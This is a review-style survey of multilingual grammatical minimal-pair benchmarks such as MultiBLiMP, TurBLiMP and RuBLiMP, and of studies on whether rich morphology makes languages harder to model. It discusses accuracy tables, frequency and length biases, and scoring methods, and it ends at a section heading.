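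*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) presents CLAMS, a set of test sentences that uses the same constructions across languages. Native or fluent speakers wrote grammars that generate French, German, Hebrew and Russian translations of English test sentences such as *The farmer near the parents smiles*. The researchers trained one LSTM per language and another on all five languages together, and also tested mBERT.

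| Language | One-language LSTM | Five-language LSTM | mBERT, simplest sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77 | 74 | 100 |
| French | 83 | 78 | 100 |
| German | 90 | 81 | 95 |
| Hebrew | 88 | 81 | 70 |
| Russian | 85 | 76 | 65 |

The LSTM columns give average accuracy over seven constructions. The multilingual LSTM did worse than the single-language LSTMs in every language, although it was trained on five times as much text in total. It may have lacked capacity, since it was no larger than the others and the researchers reused settings chosen for a single language.

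mBERT's 65 percent on Russian sentences as simple as *The author laughs* is surprisingly low, since probes can read a verb's number from its hidden states with about 96 percent accuracy on average. The tasks differ, because a probe sees the verb and its ending, while in CLAMS mBERT has to choose the ending. The researchers also had to skip every pair in which either verb was missing from mBERT's vocabulary as a single token. For two of the seven Russian constructions, this left no pairs at all.

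Across the five languages, the LSTMs tended to be more accurate in languages with more complex morphology (a rank correlation of 0.4), while mBERT tended to be less accurate in them (−0.9). This difference may be because the LSTMs were trained on equal amounts of text in each language and mBERT was not, but five languages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How MultiBLiMP builds its pairs

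CLAMS needed an expert for each language. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the process with UD and UniMorph, a database that lists inflected word forms with their lemmas and features. Their program works in four steps:

1. It searches the treebanks for a verb linked to a subject, and skips sentences with typos, foreign words or joined subjects.
2. It checks that the language really requires agreement in that situation.
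3. It looks up a form of the same verb with a different number, person or gender, and substitutes it to make the unacceptable sentence.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs of each type and favours rare words and unusual distances, so that common patterns do not dominate.

The check in the second step matters because a model should not lose points for preferring a correct sentence. In Turkish, both *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *Oğlanlar yürüyor* mean "the boys are walking", with a plural and a singular verb. The program therefore estimates from the treebank how often the verb matches its subject:

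P(verb is plural | subject is plural, order of subject and verb)

For subjects before the verb, this value is 0.99 in Dutch and 0.16 in Turkish. A statistical test then checks whether the true value is above or below 0.9. If it is clearly below, the program discards that type of pair, as it does for Turkish plural subjects. If the test is inconclusive, the program keeps the pairs but marks the agreement as uncertain. In 14 of the 101 languages, all the agreement is uncertain. Subject-verb and verb-subject orders get separate tests because the rules can differ. An Arabic verb, for instance, does not take plural marking when it precedes its subject.

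The result is 128,321 pairs. For finite verbs, 90 languages have pairs for number, 87 for person and 34 for gender. Participles, as in French *la fille est tombée* ("the girl fell"), add number pairs in 35 languages and gender pairs in 26.

### What the pairs leave out

The tests leave out languages whose verbs do not agree with their subjects, such as Chinese and Japanese, and Indo-European languages are heavily represented. They also do not test case or word order. In a Russian pair, the subject's nominative ending may help a model find the right noun, but no pair requires the model to choose a case. Jumelet and colleagues plan to add word order in a second version.

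The program also removes syncretic forms, which are identical across grammatical categories such as singular and plural. *The deer walks* and *the deer walk* are both correct, so they cannot form a pair, and most English past-tense verbs have one form for all subjects. This filter is necessary, but it limits the benchmark to cases where a language's forms are distinct. The benchmark has 770 pairs for English and 3,832 for Russian.

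Frequency is a more serious problem. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives counts from a large English corpus in which *know* appears about twelve times as often as *knows*, but *is* appears two and a half times as often as *are*. A model that always chose the more common form of *know* would be right for every plural subject and wrong for every singular one. If a language's test pairs have equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, such a model scores 50 percent. But in Turkish, only singular subjects remain after the agreement check. Every number pair contrasts a correct singular verb with a wrong plural one, so a model could get them all right by always preferring the singular. Models may likewise reject wrong first- and second-person forms because they are rare in written text.

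Rare words matter less when both sentences contain them, because they lower the probability of both. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt a standard set of English pairs with common, rare and very rare words. The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but the accuracy of seven models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, and it barely fell on pairs that tested word forms. The experiment varied the words that both sentences share, so it did not test cases where the wrong form is much rarer than the right one.

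Automatically generated pairs can also be faulty. Jumelet and colleagues checked samples in some languages, but checking all 101 by hand would have cost too much. A related benchmark, *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how common errors might be. It uses treebanks in 33 languages, mostly from UD, to test words that normally need a negation, like *anymore*. In Turkish, for example, *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı* ("Ahmet didn't do anything") becomes unacceptable with the positive verb *yaptı*. When speakers of 17 languages reviewed samples of the pairs, they flagged a pair as not showing the intended contrast in 9.6 percent of their judgements overall and 30 percent in English. The overall error rate was probably lower, because the samples deliberately included pairs that models got badly wrong. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty pairs they found.

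Güven and colleagues also tested a simple model that uses only five-word sequences. It scored 89.5 percent in Finnish and 52.8 percent in Czech, so a high Finnish score on their benchmark requires little knowledge of sentence structure. MultiBLiMP would benefit from the same baseline. Another option is to have linguists write the test items, as *M-GATE* (2026) does in 30 languages for grammatical phenomena that English lacks.

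### Accuracy by model and language

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 multilingual models and compared them with Goldfish, a collection of small models with 125 million parameters, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model of each family. "Rare" covers the 60 percent of languages with the least text on the web, and "common" the 10 percent with the most.

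| Model | Rare | Middle | Common | English | The 70 Goldfish languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 93.2 | 90.2 |
| Aya 32B | 75.7 | 89.4 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74.1 | 89.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 74.4 | 84.6 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
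| Goldfish | – | – | – | 96.4 | 93.8 | – |

The overall averages somewhat overstate the models' performance across languages. If each of the 101 languages counts equally, Gemma 3 averages about 83 percent, so the published 90.2 percent must give more weight to languages with many pairs. Some of the lowest scores are based on very few pairs, such as 11 percent in Tupinambá, which has nine.

Results for individual languages show more clearly where multilingual models fall behind.

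| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 3,832 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Hungarian | 845 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 97.5 |
| Turkish | 1,742 | 94.1 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| Finnish | 2,570 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Basque | 273 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
| Icelandic | 2,801 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Welsh | 1,120 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 99.4 |
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 96.9 |
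| Erzya | 464 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 73.7 |

Rich inflection alone does not prevent high scores. Gemma 3 scores 24 points lower on Northern Sami, an inflected relative of Finnish, than on Finnish itself, but the small Goldfish model does about equally well on both. The gap must come from how the large models learned Northern Sami, most likely from how little of it they saw.

Goldfish was significantly better than every multilingual model in 14 languages: Albanian, Buriat, Catalan, Erzya, Faroese, Galician, Icelandic, Ligurian, Marathi, Northern Kurdish, Northern Sami, Welsh, Wolof and Yakut. It was significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 languages and worse in 7. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the large models do worse because they were trained on less text in these languages, because that text was of lower quality, or because many languages share one network.

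For widely used languages, the benchmark no longer separates good models from very good ones. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple" because even Goldfish averages 95.8 percent on European languages.

### What predicts a correct choice

To find out what made pairs easy or hard, Jumelet and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the margins of Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Goldfish. They used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, to estimate how much text each language has on the web, because most developers do not publish their training data.

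Languages with more web text tended to have larger margins in the two multilingual models, but not in Goldfish, whose training data varies much less in size between languages. This supports the view that the amount of text explains much of the difference between languages. But the analysis did not measure morphology or word order, so it cannot rule out an effect of either.

Margins were also smaller when the sentence was improbable overall, when the right verb form split into more tokens than the wrong one, and when a noun with the wrong number stood between subject and verb. The distance between subject and verb did not reduce margins. Person pairs had the largest margins. The researchers attribute this to pronouns like *I* and *you* being few and easy to learn. The rarity of first- and second-person verbs in writing could also contribute.

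Larger models did better. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points after accounting for size and model family.

### Models released in 2026

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) ran a slightly smaller version of MultiBLiMP on newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. They weighted every language equally. Before post-training, Gemma 4 31B scored 98.9 percent in the seven languages with the most web text and 68.6 percent in the 36 with the least. Gemma 3 27B scored 98.6 and 66.7 percent, so the newer model narrowed the gap by only 1.6 points.

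Among the largest models of the six families tested, Gemma 4 31B lost the most accuracy in post-training, falling from 85.6 to 76.1 percent. It began to score errors such as *Many details remains to be worked out* above the correct sentences. The pairs it newly got wrong were mostly ones it had previously got right by small margins. But even among pairs with equal margins, new errors were more likely in languages with little text. Part of the fall may come from the test format, because the researchers scored the original models on plain sentences and the post-trained ones on sentences inside a chat template.

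Chen and Jumelet also put a short cue in front of both sentences, such as *Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch* ("This is a sentence in German"). This raised the original Gemma 4's accuracy to 88.4 percent. Across the post-trained models, the cue helped most in languages with little text. A single sentence in a rare language may not be enough for a model to identify the language, so some low scores probably understate its grammatical ability.

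### Models that only give answers

Companies that sell access to closed models usually do not let users read the probability of a given sentence. Researchers can instead show such a model both sentences in a pair and ask which is grammatical. The result then depends on whether the model can interpret the question, including the word "grammatical", and answer in the right format. The model also processes the two sentences together, which never happens when researchers compare probabilities. Its answer shows which sentence it chose but not how close the choice was.

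In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), Hu and Levy found that prompting models with questions about language gave worse results than measuring probabilities, and that the two methods often disagreed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared the two methods on English pairs and reached the conclusion in its title.

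Chen and Jumelet used both methods on the same open models, and their results show how much the choice of method matters. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy after post-training.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking for "1" or "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |
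| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |

Gemma 4 ranks second to last by one method and first by the other. Llama 3.1's accuracy is close to chance when it is prompted for an answer, although it assigns the right sentence a higher probability in most pairs. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the answers.

Neither MultiBLiMP study includes a closed model. In its review of other multilingual tests, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that open models lag significantly behind closed ones in judging whether sentences are acceptable. The two methods give very different results for Llama 3.1, so some of the closed models' lead could come from being better at answering questions rather than from knowing more grammar.

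## Minimal pairs written for single languages with rich morphology

MultiBLiMP tests only whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. Jumelet and colleagues did not include other errors, such as a Turkish object in the wrong case or a Basque verb that does not agree with its object, but specialists in single languages have written pairs for them. One Turkish test also repeats the same pairs in all six orders of subject, object and verb.

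### Sixteen kinds of error in Turkish

Başar and colleagues wrote ten pairs by hand for each of the 16 grammatical phenomena in TurBLiMP. They expanded each set to 100 pairs using replacement words suggested by BERTurk, a Turkish masked language model, and checked every result. A program then made further substitutions to reach 1,000 pairs per phenomenon.

They tested 13 models and asked 30 native speakers to rate a sample of the sentences from 1 to 7. The human gap in the table is the average rating of acceptable sentences minus that of unacceptable ones, after standardising for how each person used the scale. The other columns give percent accuracy on some of the phenomena. "Small Goldfish" is a model trained on just five megabytes of Turkish.

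| Phenomenon | Human gap | Small Goldfish | BERTurk | EuroLLM 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject agreement | 1.80 | 44.4 | 98.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Case of a direct object | 1.88 | 56.1 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Relative clauses | 1.62 | 48.3 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 81.5 |
| Ellipsis | 1.36 | 33.0 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| Scrambling | 1.54 | 74.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Determiners | 1.20 | 18.1 | 99.3 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
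| Island effects | 1.00 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Passives | 1.06 | 100.0 | 81.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Average of all 16 | – | 63.3 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |

The three larger models have almost the same average but different weaknesses. All seven multilingual models in the study did worse on relative clauses than on subject agreement. In the relative clause *gözetmenin uyardığı öğrenci* ("the student whom the proctor warned"), the word for "proctor" is in the genitive and the participle has a matching possessive ending. The ungrammatical version puts "proctor" in the accusative instead. MultiBLiMP has no pairs of this kind, so its Turkish scores don't reflect this weakness.

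Some of the high scores are weak evidence of grammatical knowledge. The small Goldfish model does no better than guessing on subject agreement, yet it gets every passive pair right. Turkish allows *Sabah okul bahçesinde koşuldu*, roughly "there was running in the school yard this morning", but not with *öğrenciler tarafından* ("by the students") added. The wrong sentence is therefore longer, and generative models tend to give longer sentences a lower probability whether or not they are grammatical. BERTurk tends to favour longer sentences, possibly because the extra words give it more context for predicting the others, and this bias may help explain its low score on passives. In the determiner pairs, the wrong sentence is shorter because it lacks *bir* ("a"), so the length bias works against Goldfish. Başar and Bisazza (2026), in *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language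 Models*, add that an uneven mix of morphemes can also skew the results.

Length affects TurBLiMP's test of negation too, where the wrong sentence usually contains an extra word such as *hiç* ("ever"). The Turkish pair described earlier from Güven and colleagues changes only the verb, from *yapmadı* ("didn't do") to *yaptı* ("did"). Their model of five-word sequences scored 40.7 percent in Turkish and 89.1 percent in Lithuanian. They point out that Turkish marks negation with a suffix, which is hard to capture for a model that treats whole words as units. A high Turkish score on their test is therefore better evidence of grammatical knowledge than a high Lithuanian one.

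Ellipsis was the hardest phenomenon for most of the larger models. Turkish lets a speaker leave out the first verb only if both halves of the sentence have the same word order. The acceptable sentence in the published example is *Mağazada ceketi Pelin ve pantolonu Cem seçti*, literally "in the shop the jacket Pelin and the trousers Cem chose". The unacceptable version puts the subject first in the second half, as *Cem pantolonu*.

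Başar and colleagues argue that changes in word order cannot be the general problem, because the models do very well on scrambling, where the wrong sentence puts an object after the verb of its subordinate clause. But the right sentence in scrambling has the more common word order, while in ellipsis, at least in the published example, the wrong one does, because *Cem pantolonu seçti* is ordinary subject-object-verb order. A model that just assigns higher probability to common word orders would pass scrambling and fail ellipsis. The Goldfish results fit this explanation. When the training text grew from 100 megabytes to a gigabyte, accuracy on ellipsis fell from 68.0 to 14.9 percent, while accuracy on scrambling stayed above 99 percent. Of the 30 speakers, 27 gave the acceptable ellipsis sentences higher ratings on average.

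### The same pairs in six orders

For the word order experiment, Başar and colleagues used 100 transitive pairs and 100 ditransitive ones (with a direct and an indirect object), and arranged each in all six orders. In each pair, the wrong sentence has an object in the wrong case. The verb *bayılmak* ("to love"), for example, takes a dative object, so *şarkıya* is right and the accusative *şarkıyı* is wrong. The table shows the acceptable sentence in each order, with the frequency of that order in a corpus of adult speech and in BOUN, a Turkish treebank.

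| Order | "I love this song" | Speech, % | Treebank, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object-verb (SOV) | *Ben bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* | 48.0 | 59.5 |
| Subject-verb-object (SVO) | *Ben bayılıyorum bu şarkıya* | 25.0 | 5.9 |
| Object-subject-verb (OSV) | *Bu şarkıya ben bayılıyorum* | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Object-verb-subject (OVS) | *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum ben* | 13.0 | 22.4 |
| Verb-subject-object (VSO) | *Bayılıyorum ben bu şarkıya* | 6.0 | 6.8 |
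| Verb-object-subject (VOS) | *Bayılıyorum bu şarkıya ben* | 0.0 | 0.9 |

All six orders are grammatical, unlike most of the shuffled sentences in earlier experiments. Both sentences in a pair have the same order, so a model cannot choose correctly just by preferring common orders. The next table gives accuracy in percent and the human gap, with transitive sentences first and ditransitive ones second.

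| Order | EuroLLM | BERTurk | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 97 / 98 | 99 / 98 | 1.98 / 1.81 |
| SVO | 91 / 97 | 98 / 96 | 1.92 / 1.56 |
| OSV | 81 / 92 | 99 / 96 | 1.81 / 1.47 |
| OVS | 89 / 94 | 100 / 98 | 1.70 / 1.62 |
| VSO | 82 / 95 | 96 / 95 | 1.68 / 1.45 |
| VOS | 84 / 86 | 96 / 74 | 1.75 / 1.29 |

EuroLLM's accuracy on transitive sentences drops by 16 points between SOV and OSV order. With 100 pairs per order, that drop is too large to be chance, but the differences among 81, 82 and 84 percent are not meaningful. BERTurk's accuracy hardly changes except on ditransitive sentences in VOS order, where it gets about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

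EuroLLM's accuracy is almost the same in VSO and OSV order, so left-to-right processing does not explain its errors. Word order could affect a generative model's accuracy because the model can use the verb to predict the object's ending in VSO order, but not in OSV order, where the object comes first.

The speakers did better than the models in the hardest word orders. All 30 speakers rated the acceptable transitive sentences higher on average than the unacceptable ones in five of the six orders, and 29 did so in the sixth, OVS. For ditransitive sentences, at least 28 speakers did so in every order. The gap between their two average ratings shrank more in ditransitive sentences than in transitive ones, perhaps because a wrong case is easier to notice when there are fewer nouns. EuroLLM showed the reverse pattern in most orders.

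Başar and colleagues infer from the models' large margins in OVS order that the models follow word-order frequencies in writing more closely than those in speech, since SVO is the second most common order in speech. The accuracy results support this less clearly, because EuroLLM did slightly better in SVO than in OVS order.

Even the written frequencies are uncertain. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a collection of Turkish language-understanding tasks, estimates that OSV, OVS, VSO and VOS together make up 3.07 percent of clauses with an expressed subject and object, compared with about 35 percent in BOUN. The two figures come from different types of text, and the lower one relies on automatically parsed sentences.

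Turkish speakers also tend to omit subjects that are clear from the verb. The same analysis found no subject in 73.64 percent of finite clauses. Most of the original TurBLiMP sentences also lacked a subject, so Başar and colleagues added words like *ben* ("I") to create the six orders. The experiment therefore leaves out the most natural form of many of these sentences, such as *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum* ("I love this song").

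The pairs also test a narrower skill than understanding who did what to whom. In *Ben bu şarkıya bayılıyorum*, the verb ending already identifies the subject as "I", and a song cannot love a person, so the pair tests only whether the model has learned that this verb requires the dative. To test whether models use case to identify participants, researchers would need sentences like *Masha lyubit Vanyu*, in which either noun could plausibly be the subject.

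### Subordinate clauses with more suffixes

Turkish forms most subordinate clauses by adding suffixes to the verb. "He thinks that I love this song" is *Bu şarkıya bayıldığımı sanıyor*, roughly "he thinks my loving this song". The word *bayıldığımı* contains the suffix linguists call -DIK, which turns the verb into a noun, followed by possessive and accusative endings. Speakers can also keep the ordinary finite verb, as in *Bu şarkıya bayılıyorum sanıyor*, but this is much less common.

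Başar and colleagues put the object-case pairs into both kinds of clause, and into clauses with suffixes meaning "when" and "while". The table again gives transitive results before ditransitive ones.

| Clause | EuroLLM | BERTurk | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subordination | 97.6 / 96.7 | 99.1 / 96.1 | 1.97 / 2.00 |
| Finite verb | 82 / 89 | 97 / 91 | 1.60 / 1.27 |
| -DIK | 89 / 97 | 98 / 95 | 1.95 / 1.59 |
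| "When" | 89 / 94 | 98 / 96 | 0.98 / 1.38 |
| "While" | 77 / 88 | 97 / 96 | 0.92 / 1.08 |

The finite clauses have simpler verbs than the -DIK clauses, but they were harder for both models and showed smaller gaps in the human results. A construction's frequency therefore seems to matter more here than its number of suffixes. The models' results in the first row come from the full sets of 1,000 pairs and those in the other rows from 100 pairs each, so comparisons with the baseline are less exact.

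The small gaps in human ratings for "when" and "while" clauses may have little to do with case. One acceptable sentence means roughly "He left while I was loving this song", which is odd even though its endings are correct. If speakers give such a sentence a low rating, they cannot rate the unacceptable version much lower. Başar and colleagues therefore do not conclude that these clauses are inherently difficult.

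### Basque objects, Hindi aspect and Swahili noun classes

In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) used templates to generate minimal pairs for one phenomenon in each of three languages: Basque, Hindi and Swahili. They made 1,000 pairs for each sentence structure and tested 18 versions of five multilingual model families, including mBERT and XLM-R.

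The Basque pairs test the auxiliary, a helper verb that agrees with the object as well as the subject:

| *Saltzaileak* | *tomateak* | *prestatu* | *zituen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| salesman-ERGATIVE.SINGULAR | tomato-ABSOLUTIVE.PLURAL | prepare | he/she-them-PAST |

The sentence means "The salesman prepared the tomatoes". The wrong version ends in *zuen*, which marks a singular object. It still agrees with the subject, so a test of subject agreement alone would miss the error. Kryvosheieva and Levy also made the subject singular whenever the object was plural and vice versa, so a model that wrongly linked the plural marker *-it-* with the subject would fail.

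Average accuracy in Basque was 74.1 percent, and the best model, the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, reached 92.6. Models had the most difficulty with sentences containing indirect objects, even when the test concerned agreement with another noun. At least one model scored significantly below chance on every structure with an indirect object. In the Basque treebank, indirect objects are about an eighth as common as subjects. They also require a separate set of auxiliary forms, so a model cannot infer the right form from the more common sentences that lack indirect objects.

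In Hindi, the subject of a transitive verb takes the marker *ne* when the verb is in the perfective aspect, which presents an action as complete. A sentence with *ne* should therefore have *khāyā* ("ate"), and one without it should have the habitual *khātā* ("eats"). The models averaged 87.3 percent accuracy, and nearly all did significantly better than chance on every structure.

mBERT was the exception. It preferred the habitual form with or without *ne*, and so scored below chance on all three structures with the marker. A test without *ne* sentences would have made mBERT look competent. Simple frequency does not seem to explain the bias, because a Hindi treebank has slightly more perfective verbs than habitual ones (641 against 515).

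Swahili nouns belong to classes, which other words mark with prefixes. In *Nyumba za wanasayansi hawa wazee ni nyekundu* ("The houses of these old scientists are red"), *nyekundu* ("red") agrees with *nyumba* ("houses"). The wrong form, *wekundu*, agrees with the nearer noun, *wanasayansi* ("scientists"). The models' average accuracy was 50.4 percent, no better than guessing, and the best model reached only 60.1 percent. Models did best when a single noun separated the subject from a verb, and much worse when "these" and "old" also came between them.

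Ten speakers of each language judged five pairs per structure. A structure passed if most speakers chose the intended sentence in at least four of the five pairs. Two of the eight Swahili structures failed and the researchers excluded them, so the low model scores come only from structures on which speakers reliably saw the contrast.

### Russian, Urdu, Tatar and Lithuanian

*RuBLiMP* (2024) introduced 45 sets of 1,000 Russian pairs, covering 12 phenomena, and tested 25 models. Its sentences come from existing texts, which raises the risk that a model has memorised the correct version. The researchers therefore measured the probability each model gave to the least likely words in a sentence. They removed sentences in which even these words were unusually easy to predict, because such sentences may have been in the model's training data. Experts wrote the rules for creating errors, and 20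 native speakers with a background in linguistics confirmed that the pairs showed the intended contrasts.

The models were good at detecting errors in word form and agreement, but did worse than people on structural relations, negation, transitivity and tense. A model's high agreement scores in Russian are therefore a poor guide to how well it handles the rest of Russian grammar.

Táboas García and Wanner (2025), in *Assessing the Agreement Competence of Large Language Models*, stayed with agreement but looked beyond the subject and verb. Linguists wrote tests for Russian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, including whether a Russian adjective matches its noun in case, number and gender. The researchers also measured how strongly each of 25 models preferred the right form:

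score = average of P(right form) / [P(right form) + P(wrong form)]

The score is averaged over the possible wrong forms. If a model gives the right form a probability of 0.06 and the only wrong one 0.04, it scores 0.6, whereas under ordinary accuracy the item would count as fully correct. Models did reasonably well overall but struggled with complex constructions. Monolingual models did better than multilingual ones.

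UrBLiMP (2025) extends this kind of testing to Urdu with 5,696 pairs on ten phenomena. TatBLiMP (2026) follows the design of TurBLiMP for Tatar, a language related to Turkish, with 1,248 pairs on 16 phenomena. Models' scores on TatBLiMP depended more on how much Tatar they were trained on than on their size.

*Evaluating The Syntactic Knowledge of Language Models on Lithuanian* (Jakubauskaitė, 2026) introduces 777 minimal pairs with 64 types of error. The pairs cover cases, prepositions, word forms such as participles, and ways of joining words or clauses. The benchmark was tested on 78 models from 13 families and was considerably harder than the Lithuanian part of MultiBLiMP, on which published scores range from 83.2 to 98.5 percent. Larger models generally did better, but the eight models built for Lithuanian did best. Four of these are Goldfish models. The other four are versions of Llama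 2 with further training on Lithuanian, so they are not monolingual in the same sense as the Goldfish models.

The test may be harder partly because it counts some common usage as an error. Nearly half of the pairs come from Lithuania's State Commission of the Lithuanian Language, most of them from a list of common mistakes found in newspapers and other publications. The list had legal force until 2019. Under the list, *Susirinko į posėdį* ("They gathered for a meeting"), with a preposition, is correct, but *Susirinko posėdžiui*, with the dative, is an error. A model that assigns a higher probability to the second sentence may have learned a usage common among Lithuanian writers. Subject-verb agreement errors are usually much clearer violations.

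The scoring method could also affect the results. Jakubauskaitė compared average log probabilities per token, while other tests add them up. Suppose the right sentence has five tokens and a total of −20, and the wrong one has six tokens and a total of −21. The right sentence has the higher total, but the wrong one has the higher average (−3.5 against −4.0). This could affect pairs like *labai labai laimingi* ("very, very happy") and the rejected *labai ir labai laimingi*, which adds the common word *ir* ("and"). *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a benchmark for Romanian, also warns that adjusting for length or frequency can change results.

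### Grammatical sentences that sound odd

A grammatical word order can still be wrong for the situation. Hoffman's *Generating Context-Appropriate Word Orders in Turkish* describes a program that chooses a word order based on a sentence's topic and its focus, the part the speaker wants to emphasise. Turkish usually puts the focus just before the verb, so *Bu şarkıya ben bayılıyorum* is a good answer to "Who loves this song?" but an odd one to "What do you love?"

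A model that sees the sentence alone has to allow for all the situations in which someone might say it. For a given message, the probability of an order is

P(order) = Σ P(context) × P(order | context)

where the sum runs over possible contexts. An order that is perfect in one rare context will have a low probability overall. If a model prefers SOV to OSV, it may simply have learned that people seldom need the OSV version.

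Correcting for the frequency of words does not solve this. Başar and colleagues also scored sentences with SLOR, a measure that subtracts the probability the words would have individually and divides by length:

SLOR = [log P(sentence) − Σ log P(word)] / length

The six Turkish word orders contain the same words and have the same length, so the correction is essentially the same for all of them, and a rare order remains improbable. Comparing the right and wrong case within each order works better, because both sentences then suit roughly the same contexts.

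Human ratings can show whether a sentence is bad or only unusual, but the published Turkish figures are of limited help because they give only the difference between the ratings of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A difference of 1.7 could mean that speakers fully accept the acceptable sentence in OVS order, or that they find both sentences somewhat worse than in SOV order. The average rating of the acceptable sentences in each order would distinguish these possibilities. Each of the survey's two versions also had only three acceptable and three unacceptable sentences per order, and 17 of the 30 participants were linguistics students.

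Researchers learn even less about degrees of acceptability when they ask people to choose between two sentences, because someone who finds both strange still has to pick one. According to *BLiMP-RO*, the majority agreed with the intended answer for 96.4 percent of the sampled pairs in the original English BLiMP, while individual judgements agreed with it 88.6 percent of the time. Those figures help researchers identify faulty pairs.

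Jakubauskaitė had 120 Lithuanian speakers rate sentences from 192 of the 777 pairs on a seven-point scale. Each person saw only one sentence from a pair, so the ratings did not depend on spotting the difference. Such ratings are especially useful for disputed usage, because if speakers fully accept *Susirinko posėdžiui*, a model's preference for it is not evidence of poor grammar.

For word order, speakers would need to rate each sentence both alone and after a question that makes its order natural, and researchers could give models the same questions. If the question raised both the human ratings and the model's probability for an OSV sentence, the model's low probability without the question would probably be due to the missing context. If only the human ratings rose, the model would probably not have learned when Turkish speakers use that order.

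## Statistical comparisons of scores across languages

Scores on TurBLiMP and on the list of Lithuanian newspaper errors do not show whether models handle Turkish or Lithuanian better, because the tests contain different kinds of mistake. To find out whether morphology itself makes a language harder, researchers have mostly measured how well a model predicts text, which is cruder but works for any text. They train a model on each language, test it on new text and check whether the results are statistically related to the amount of inflection. Studies since 2018 have reached several conflicting answers.

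### Predicting translations of the same text

In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018) used proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages, so that every model had to predict roughly the same content. They measured surprisal in bits, −log₂ P(text), which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

Dividing the bits by the length of the text would favour languages with long spellings. Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* both mean "coup", and if each costs 12 bits, Czech needs four bits per letter and German two. The researchers therefore used the length of the English translation for every language:

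bits per English character = bits for the text / characters in its English translation

French was harder than English for a character-based LSTM by the fairer measure (0.92 bits against 0.85), although it looked easier by the ordinary one (0.78 against 0.85).

The researchers also counted the inflectional categories each language distinguishes, from 6 in English to 198 in Finnish. Languages with more categories tended to require more bits (a rank correlation of 0.59). When the researchers replaced every word with its lemma, the correlation disappeared. Finnish fell from 1.05 bits to 0.79, below the 0.83 for lemmatized English.

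Cotterell and colleagues concluded that inflection caused the differences in scores between languages. But lemmatizing, which replaces each word with its dictionary form, removes content along with endings. Finnish *talossa* becomes *talo* and loses the meaning "in", whereas English *in the house* keeps its preposition. Lemmatized Finnish may be easier to predict than the original partly because it expresses less. Cotterell and colleagues left open whether the endings carry extra information or the models fail to predict endings that are predictable in principle.

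A year later, largely the same team failed to reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added Bible translations, for a total of 69 languages, and estimated a difficulty d for each language j from

bits for sentence i in language j = nᵢ × exp(dⱼ) × noise

where nᵢ is the amount of information in the sentence, whatever language expresses it. With better-tuned models, the correlation with inflectional categories in the parliamentary data fell to about 0.1 and was no longer significant. Finnish had become much easier. Lithuanian, with 152 categories, was among the easiest languages, and German, with 38, was among the hardest.

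The number of different words in the training text predicted difficulty much better, at least for models that read subword tokens. Morphology could still contribute to difficulty, since inflection is one of the main sources of different words. In the parliamentary data, the two measures correlated at 0.69, and Mielke and colleagues accepted that the original claim might still be true.

Their Bibles also show how much a translator can affect the result. For subword models, the standard deviation of difficulty was 0.076 across all 106 Bibles and about 0.05 across the 11 German ones.

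### Type-token ratio and the choice of units

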